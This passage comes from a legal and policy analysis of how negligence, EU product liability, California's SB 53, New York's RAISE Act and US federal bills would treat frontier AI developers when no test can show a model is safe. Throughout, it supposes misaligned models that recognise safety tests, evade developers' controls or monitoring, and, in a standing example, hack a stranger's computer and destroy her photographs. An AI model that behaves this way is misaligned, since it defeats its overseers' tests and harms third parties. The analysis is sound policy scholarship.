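No American court appears to have decided what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over harm to a teenage chatbot user. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider whether the company had taken reasonable care.

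*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question more directly. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o ahead of a rival. In a November 2025 filing that Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI answered that it had carried out "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and that the model had passed. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, such testing is relevant but not decisive. A jury could ask whether the tests measured the danger at issue, and whether the company could have spent longer on them, since extra time is usually easier to obtain than a new kind of test.

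Choi and Chinmayi Sharma have suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. Malpractice law generally defers to established medical practice, so a similar standard would give developers a clearer rule. But it would also let the industry largely set its own standard of care, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do. Deference makes sense for a large profession that has learned from long experience, but not yet for a few companies that change their methods every few months.

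Malpractice law also has an encouraging precedent for the spread of new tests. Many doctors were wary of medical X-rays after Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated them in 1895. According to Hurwitz and Lu, X-rays soon became standard practice, partly because courts admitted them as evidence and surgeons wanted the images for their own protection.

If a frontier developer records that its model recognises safety tests, a future opponent in court can use that record as proof that the developer knew its clean results were unreliable. Ramakrishnan fears that liability will therefore discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check their work before anyone is harmed. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) instead gives liability the leading role. A developer that must pay for harm regardless of what its tests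 found has less reason to avoid running them, but it would still have reason to avoid creating evidence that its model could cause the harm.

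## Infected blood and asbestos: product liability for risks that could not be detected

A company that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence for the harm it causes, but it may be liable under strict product liability. A 1985 European directive requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so a company can run the best tests available and still be liable.

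The directive's development-risk defence exempts a producer from liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Suppose a company starts selling a glue, and ten years later chemists discover that one of its ingredients damages the lungs in a way nobody had imagined. The company would not have to compensate people harmed by glue it sold before the discovery.

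It is less clear whether the defence covers a producer that knows some of its products are dangerous but cannot tell which ones. A frontier developer may be in that position, because it knows that models can be misaligned but has no conclusive test for whether its own model is.

### Knowledge beyond industry practice

When the United Kingdom implemented the directive, it based the defence on what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording turned strict liability back into negligence because a company could avoid liability by taking its industry's standard precautions.

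In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that a producer relying on the defence must prove that even the most advanced knowledge at the time would not have revealed the defect. The defence does not depend on the industry's practices and safety standards or on what the producer actually knew. The Commission still lost the case because it could not cite any British ruling that had applied the wording too leniently.

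The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible. Its adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of an academic in Manchuria who publishes a finding only in a local Chinese-language journal. He thought it unfair to presume that a European manufacturer had read it. Apart from such cases, Tesauro thought that one isolated scientific opinion about a product's potential danger was enough to make the risk foreseeable. Mr Justice Burton of England's High Court discussed this opinion in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001) and suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian paper might be unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory.

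A frontier developer would therefore have to take account of university papers on evaluation awareness even if no competitor acts on them. If a rival secretly discovered that a popular deception test fails, that would probably not count against the developer, but the developer's own secret discovery should, because it has access to its own research. The defence gives developers little reason to avoid investigating, because other people's published research counts against them anyway. But a developer that publishes a better test may make the defence unavailable to itself and its rivals.

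### One bag in a hundred

The National Blood Authority case concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions on or after 1 March 1988. Blood specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified hepatitis agent. They thought 1 to 3 percent of British blood was infected. An American company announced in May 1988 that it had identified the hepatitis C virus, and another company published details of a screening test in April 1989. Britain began routine screening in September 1991.

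Patients often need several bags of blood, each from a different donor. If 1 percent of bags carry the virus, a patient who receives ten bags has a roughly 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of receiving at least one infected bag. If 3 percent carry it, the chance is about 26 percent.

The claimants argued only that infected blood was defective, and did not accuse the blood authorities of negligence. The authorities replied that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible, so the public could expect them only to take every reasonably available precaution. They also had no choice about supplying blood, since hospitals needed it.

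Burton rejected this argument and held that whether a producer could have avoided the harm is irrelevant to whether its product is defective. Otherwise, victims would have to argue about which tests had existed, what they cost and why the producer had not used them, and the case would in effect become a negligence trial. He had just heard roughly 20 days of such evidence. Patients expected clean blood, and doctors who knew of the risk of infection rarely mentioned it, so the public had never accepted that risk.

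The authorities then argued, under the development-risk defence, that no accessible knowledge would have let them find the virus in a particular bag. Burton held that the defence covers only risks that nobody knows about. Once knowledge of a risk is accessible, "the producer continues to produce and supply at his own risk". A producer that knows of a risk can at least insure itself, and Burton thought it would defeat the directive's purpose to excuse one that kept supplying the product merely because it could not tell which items were dangerous.

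In case a higher court disagreed, Burton also considered what the authorities could have done. He found that useful precautions had been available. Before a direct test existed, the authorities could have used "surrogate" tests, which look for indirect signs of infection such as a raised level of a liver enzyme. On this alternative reasoning, the blood was defective from March 1988, and the infection was discoverable in individual donations from March 1990.

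Surrogate tests have a rough counterpart in AI. A developer can check a model's internal activity for patterns associated with deception. This does not reveal the model's aims, but it may show where to look more closely. The early direct test for hepatitis C was also imperfect, catching about 90 percent of donations carrying the most common British strain but only about 30 percent of those carrying other strains. A developer that skipped an imperfect test would have a weak argument that the problem was undetectable.

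In *The Hepatitis C case*, the law firm CMS calls the judgment the UK's first major decision on strict liability. No higher court reviewed it because the government chose not to appeal, telling Parliament that it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty (Hansard, 2001). English judges have since partly departed from the judgment. In two cases about artificial hips, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), they held that whether a risk was avoidable can be relevant to whether a product is defective. Those rulings mainly concern the meaning of "defective" and leave Burton's reading of the defence largely unchanged.

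### More generous readings of the defence

Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether the defence covers known risks that nobody can detect in the particular item. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to the producer of a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a crack that nobody could have detected. The risk that refillable bottles of fizzy water could explode was already known, so it was not a development risk.

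In 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence in a case about blood infected with HIV. The donor had given blood in the "window phase", the period soon after infection when the usual tests cannot yet detect the virus. The court held that the blood was defective but did not hold the blood foundation liable, because screening for such early infections had not been practically possible.

Australia's Federal Court reached a similar result in 2000 in a case about oysters contaminated with hepatitis A. The trade knew that oysters could carry the virus but could not detect it in the particular oysters sold. The Australian statute's wording was more favourable to the sellers than the European text, because it refers to "that defect" in the goods that caused the loss. Burton doubted that the lawyers in either the Dutch or the Australian case had argued the point he had to decide.

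Burton's reading fits the purpose of strict liability better than the more generous one. A patient who does not know about the danger can neither avoid it nor insure against it, whereas the producer knows about it and can at least set money aside. The more generous reading still has some appeal, because the directive aims to divide risk fairly and a producer can do little about a flaw it cannot find. Jane Stapleton, a leading scholar of product liability, thought the defence seemed to cover well-known risks and gave infected blood as an example.

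### Whether misalignment is a known risk

Whether the defence covers misalignment depends on Spradley's distinction between unknowable and undiscoverable risks. On Burton's reading, it covers only unknowable risks, and misalignment looks undiscoverable rather than unknowable. If one isolated scientific opinion can make a risk foreseeable, the attack on Hugging Face and the many published warnings about misaligned models are more than enough to make misalignment foreseeable.

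The best reply is that this describes the risk too broadly. Everyone knows that a new drug might have an unforeseen side effect, and if such general knowledge ruled out the defence, no drug company could use it. The blood specialists knew what illness the blood could cause, how it reached the patient and roughly how many donations were infected. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many models are misaligned. A new model is also a new design that may have new faults, whereas each bag of blood came from the same supply.

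This reply works only for some harms. If an agent breaks into another company's computers to complete a task, its developer cannot plausibly call the danger unknown, because models have already done this. The developer has a much better argument if a model causes harm through a mechanism that no researcher had described. But a risk can count as known before its mechanism is fully understood. The claims in the blood case ran from 1 March 1988, more than two months before anyone announced the identity of the virus. Until that announcement, doctors knew only that something other than hepatitis A or B was making patients ill.

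AI models also differ from blood in that every copy of a model contains the same weights, so if one copy is misaligned, the others are too. Burton could call the infected bags non-standard because 99 bags out of 100 were fine, but a misaligned model would be a standard product with a harmful design. He expected harder cases in that category, although he would still have ignored avoidability.

### The 2024 directive and software

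*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern earlier products. They presumably cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released three weeks before that date, unless OpenAI later changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

The new definition of "product" expressly includes software, which the 1985 directive did not mention. According to the recitals of *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this covers AI systems and software that people use over the internet, but not information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot that deletes a user's photographs is plainly malfunctioning software, but courts may disagree about whether a chatbot's bad medical advice is a software defect or just information.

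Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or data. Property used exclusively for work does not count, nor does data used for professional purposes. A company that suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on other law, as would a person who lost money but suffered none of the listed kinds of damage. National law cannot cap the compensation.

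### Knowledge gained after release

Article 11 keeps the development-risk defence but changes when knowledge is assessed. The 1985 directive referred only to knowledge at the time the producer put the product into circulation. The new text adds "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers normally keeps control until it retires the model.

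Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027, and in June a university publishes a test that exposes deceptive behaviour in it. In August the model, still running on the developer's servers, destroys a family's data. Under the old rule, only the knowledge available in January would count, but under the new one the developer would probably have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect by August.

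Because of the word "or", a developer could argue that it may choose whichever date suits it. That reading would make the extension pointless, and the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control. The text is less clear about harm that occurs before the discovery. If the model had destroyed the data in March, it would be odd to hold the developer liable because of a test that nobody published until June.

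The extension may also favour developers that give up control. If a company sells a downloadable model and can no longer update customers' copies, its period of control may end early. Later discoveries would then count less against it, even though it could no longer fix those copies.

The new directive doesn't clearly settle whether the defence covers known risks that are undetectable in a particular product. Its wording, whether "the defectiveness could be discovered", fits either reading. Other parts of the directive give some support to Burton's view that the defence covers only risks still unknown when a product was developed and sold. Article 18 calls the rule the "development risk defence", and a recital on defectiveness provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. But Burton's judgment does not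 bind EU courts, and the Court of Justice would have to decide.

Member states can also exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive, and Article 18 lets states keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can introduce a new exclusion only for specific categories of product. It must show that the exclusion is proportionate and serves the public interest, and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could try to exclude the defence for frontier models alone, which would make their developers liable even for risks that nobody could have known about.

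### When courts presume a defect

An injured person will usually struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. The directive lets courts order a developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and if the developer refuses, courts presume that its product is defective. They also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

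A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then need only show that the product was likely to be defective. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to establish this difficulty.

Breaching the duty to evaluate models under Article 55 of the AI Act might lead to a presumption of defect, though a developer could object that Article 55 regulates models in general and is not a product safety rule. Departing from the voluntary Code would not by itself create the presumption. A developer that complies could still be sued. The directive excuses a defect that results from obeying a legal requirement, but this defence would not cover misalignment, because no law requires it.

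The developer can rebut each presumption, but this is hard in an evidence gap, because a developer that cannot show its model is aligned will also struggle to show that the model was not defective. Once the court presumes a defect, the lack of evidence hurts the defendant, though it would protect the defendant if the claimant had to prove the defect.

### Transposition and the debate over further rules

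The EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. In Germany, new rules covering apps, software and AI systems apply from that date, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria is late, and although consultation on its draft closed on 12 November, parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

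Such delays matter because an individual normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian injured by an AI agent in January may have to rely on the older national law, although judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argues for a renewed European approach in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. One Green member argued that a dangerous product, such as a phone charger that explodes, is not considered innovative.

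### New Jersey's changing answers

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts there have also struggled with undetectable risks. An Illinois court held a hospital strictly liable for hepatitis-infected blood in 1970, but the state legislature responded by giving blood suppliers immunity. New Jersey's Supreme Court considered the state of the art in three important cases between 1982 and 1984.

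In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers made ill by asbestos sued its manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products. The court refused to allow this defence, reasoning that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices and that juries would find it confusing to decide what science could have discovered decades earlier. It also observed that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry invests in safety research.

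That last argument applies particularly well to frontier AI, because the companies that build the most capable models also employ many of the people who know how to test them. Under *Beshada*, each company has a financial reason to look for dangers before its customers find them. But more spending will not produce every discovery, and some research problems may take time.

The court largely restored the defence two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). A woman's teeth had turned grey because she took an antibiotic as a child, and she argued that its manufacturer should have warned of this side effect. The court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, but that the manufacturer must prove the information was not reasonably available. The court did not formally overrule *Beshada* but confined it to its own circumstances.

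*Feldman* makes sense for warnings, because nobody can write a useful warning about a danger that no one has imagined. It is less useful for a danger that everyone knows about but nobody can remove. A frontier developer could publish a frank account of evaluation awareness and argue that it had warned its customers, but that warning would not protect a bystander who never used the model.

In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a man dived into a shallow above-ground swimming pool, his hands slid apart on its slippery vinyl bottom, and he hit his head. The court held that a jury could find the pool defective even if nobody knew a better way to make the bottom. If the danger outweighed the pool's usefulness, the manufacturer should perhaps not have sold it at all.

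Under this rule, the developer of a frontier model could be liable even though nobody knows how to build a safer one. New Jersey's legislature restricted the rule in 1987. Under its statute, a manufacturer is generally not liable for a design if no practical and feasible alternative existed when the product left its control. A narrow exception covers products that are extremely dangerous and have little or no usefulness. A model that helps people write software and develop medicines would probably not qualify for that exception.

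### Whether AI is a product in American law

These rules help an injured person only if AI software counts as a product, and American law has not settled this question in general. Courts have long distinguished products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the book's content was not a product, but suggested that software might be different.

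In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in its conversations. This resembles the distinction between software and information in the European recitals. The distinction is hard to apply to a language model because developers design the model, which then produces the words. An agent that deletes files is easier to classify than a chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself.

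*Garcia* was an early ruling by a trial judge, and no appeal court reviewed it because the parties settled. Legislators may answer the question first. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

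### The standing example under European and American law

Suppose the developer in the standing example releases its model to everyone in January 2027. One customer asks the model to tidy some shared files. Instead, it breaks into the computer of a stranger who has never used the model and destroys the only copies of her family photographs.

Under the new European directive, the stranger would have a strong claim. She can claim compensation for the loss of private data, and breaking into her computer looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The developer's published warnings would not help much, because the recitals provide that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and she never agreed to the risk.

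The developer would then have to rely on the development-risk defence. Even if it proved that no test available anywhere would have shown that this model was misaligned, a court that followed Burton would reject the defence, because researchers already knew that models can break into other people's computers. If the court followed the Amsterdam court instead, the developer might escape liability. The developer deserves less sympathy than the blood authorities, because they had to keep supplying hospitals, while no one requires a company to release a frontier model.

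Losing such a case would not mean that the release had been illegal, since product liability normally does not require a developer to wait for permission or for better tests. A German legal handbook that Burton quoted concludes, however, that in extreme cases a producer must stop making a product that is not safe enough. A developer that expects to pay for every injury may also hold back a model that it could lawfully sell. Liability will deter it less if the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns.

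In New Jersey, the stranger would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product. If she challenged its design, the developer would answer that nobody knew how to build an equally capable model that was reliably aligned. She would do better to argue that the developer could have sold the same model with narrower permissions, or with a monitor that blocked access to other people's computers. If either change would have prevented the harm without making the model much less useful, she could succeed without showing that anyone knew how to align it.

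She might also argue that the model had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it departed from its intended design. American law generally imposes strict liability for such defects even if the manufacturer took all possible care. Developers publish detailed descriptions of how their models should behave, and a model that breaks into computers departs from them. The developer would reply that every copy of the model is exactly what training produced, so any fault was in the design. Neither argument is obviously right, because the developer chooses the training method but does not directly specify the resulting behaviour.

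If the developer had instead given only twenty vetted companies access to the model, most losses to those companies would fall outside the European directive, and the parties could decide by contract who pays for them. A member of the public could still claim compensation if the model escaped a customer's systems and destroyed her data.

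## California and New York: publishing a safety framework instead of meeting a set standard

Product liability law determines who pays after a model has hurt someone, whereas California and New York regulate frontier developers before any harm occurs. They mainly require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, and neither state sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

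Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to companies that develop such models and have annual gross revenues above $500 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. These companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework".

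According to the official digest of the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, the framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The company must also explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before release.

A duty to describe an approach gives companies a lot of discretion. SB 53 does not specify how many international standards a company must adopt, so a company could write that it reviews new ones every year and adopts those it finds useful.

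"Industry-consensus best practices" is also a lower benchmark than the Code's state of the art. In the earlier example, the fixed sabotage tasks remain the industry consensus as long as most developers use them. A California developer could therefore ignore the disguised tasks until its rivals adopted them, while a signatory to the Code might have to use them soon after publication. National and international standards don't raise the benchmark much, because existing ones mostly cover how a company organises its risk management, not which deception test it should run.

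SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
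- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition covers loss of control only on the scale of a disaster, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify. The single-incident condition can also exclude very large losses. If an agent stole $10 million from each of 200 companies in separate attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

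A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of turnover, which for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

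SB 53 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or which tests a company must run. It doesn't require an independent audit, and no state official has to approve a model before its release.

### The standing example under SB 53

Suppose the developer in the standing example publishes a framework committing it to run the loss-of-control tests other leading developers use and to have senior staff review the results before any release. It runs the tests and finds nothing alarming. Senior staff discuss the fact that the model can often recognise tests, and decide to release it.

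The developer has followed its framework. Because its release report must not mislead, the developer can't claim that testing proved the model safe, but it can truthfully report that testing found no sign of misalignment, that the model often recognises tests, and that it judged the remaining risk acceptable. SB 53 does not prevent a general release on that basis, whereas under Measure 4.2 of the Code the same admission would be a reason to hold back the release.

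### What lawmakers gave up

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Early versions required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August 2024, legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care". The final bill also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

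The two phrases lead to different results when no available test can show that a model is safe. The developer in the standing example can't give reasonable assurance of safety, but it might still show that it took reasonable care, for instance by running the best tests and limiting access. So the legislature had already dropped the wording that put the burden of proof most clearly on developers before it sent the bill to the governor.

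Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, so the veto mainly deprived the state of a way to enforce that duty itself. Under the bill, the attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety without waiting for an injured person to bring a case.

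According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several state legislatures then moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Davis Wright Tremaine describes SB 53 as an attempt by its author, Senator Scott Wiener, to achieve similar goals through disclosure and reporting.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that such a rule would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

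Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It replaced much of the original text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

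Hochul had a point, since "unreasonable risk" gives a developer little idea of how much testing is enough. The Kalkar judges upheld wording that was just as vague, but German operators could learn what it meant from the authority that licensed their plant. New York had no licensing authority, so developers there would have had to guess what a court would later decide.

Even the original ban might not have stopped the release in the standing example. The state would normally have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, which is difficult when nobody can establish how large the risk is. But it could have argued that it is unreasonable to release a model to everyone without knowing whether the model would try to escape, when the company could have started with twenty vetted customers, and a court might have agreed. Under the final Act, the state would instead need to find a broken promise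 or a misleading statement.

New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The office might, for example, require companies to explain how they interpret tests that find no problems in a model that can tell when it is being tested. It probably couldn't restore a ban that legislators had removed. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised California's SB 53 as hard to update, because it relies on an annual report from a state agency to identify outdated provisions.

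### Holding companies to their own promises

Disclosure can create a standard indirectly, because SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. If a company committed to giving an outside team 20 working days to test each model for sabotage, and then released one after 10, the attorney general could sue without proving that the model was dangerous. This kind of rule is unusually workable when there is too little evidence to tell whether a model is safe, because a court can still decide whether the company kept its commitment.

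Companies choose what to promise, so one that commits only to "appropriate testing" would be much harder to sue than a rival that promises specific tests, even if its own model were riskier. Every specific commitment adds legal risk, so a company's lawyers have reason to remove it. In a negligence case, by contrast, a court can find that a vague policy fell short of reasonable care.

A company can also put its more ambitious commitments in a separate document. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework mapped to SB 53 and the AI Act. Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. A company's duty to follow its SB 53 framework does not cover promises it makes only in a voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if the company publicly relied on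 a policy it was ignoring.

Companies can also weaken the binding framework. SB 53 requires them to review it at least once a year and to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require the justification to be a good one. A company that removed a commitment to pause from its SB 53 framework could satisfy the statute by pointing to its competitors, a justification Anthropic gave when it dropped that commitment from its voluntary policy.

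The attorney general also has to find out that a company broke a promise, and usually only the company's staff know whether it ran a test in full. SB 53's whistleblower protections may therefore matter more than its fines. The protections cover employees responsible for managing these risks who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the statute, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee who sees the company skip a test meets the first condition. An employee who thinks nobody knows whether the model is safe may meet neither, although that is the most important doubt in an evidence gap.

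### Comparing one company with another

Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, so the minimum expected of developers can rise without new legislation. If four of five developers describe using the disguised sabotage tasks, the fifth will struggle to argue that the fixed tasks still represent industry consensus. The attorney general could ask that developer how its framework incorporates a practice that all its rivals have adopted.

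*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies signs of an emerging consensus that frontier developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Companies can agree to produce such a document while disagreeing about what it should commit them to.

Comparing published frameworks puts pressure on companies that lag behind, but much less on the leaders. If all five developers rely on tests that their models can recognise as tests, none will stand out as careless to readers of the frameworks. Publication can also lower standards, because a company that sees its rivals promising less may cut its own commitments to match. Developers already do this openly when they write marginal-risk clauses.

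Regulators may eventually learn more from incident reports than from the frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the state laws, unlike one federal draft, a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring can count as a critical safety incident. These reports describe what a model did outside staged tests, but many, like logs of ordinary use, will arrive only after the model is released.

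California's legislators may soon require more than disclosure. On 7 December 2026, they introduced a package of bills that would create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### Who would judge the evidence under the federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would each let the federal government block dangerous models. The proposals differ over who judges the evidence for releasing a model and what happens when that evidence is inconclusive.

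The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would largely leave the decision to the developer. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a federal official, to assess whether their safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

An evidence gap makes that test hard to apply, as it does Hand's formula. Under the earlier range of probabilities for a $100 billion catastrophe, a model with $500 million in benefits would pass easily at the low end and fail at the high end.

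The verifier would at least have a reason to report its doubts. It must describe any limits on its assessment, and it can lose its licence if it fails to identify inadequate safeguards in a model it verified. But an unfavourable report would not by itself stop a release. The July text sets penalties for companies that fail to hire a verifier or respond to its findings, and leaves the rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory to later regulations.

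To suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Secretary could rarely do that when evidence of the risk is lacking, so the model would normally stay released. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still relies on independent verifiers and contains no binding federal safety standards.

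Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent organisations would do the testing. A company with inconclusive evidence would presumably not get approval, so the burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it does on the operator of a German reactor. But if the standard for approval were only clean results from the best available tests, the developer in the standing example could still get approval.

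Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the government itself would judge whether models are safe enough. Federal evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal or external use, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft's sponsors have described the burden of proof in two ways. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. This suggests that a developer would have to prove it met the standards. Jacobs describes a separate emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government would presumably have to demonstrate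 that danger.

The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, a developer in an evidence gap could probably still release its model, because the government would have to show the danger.
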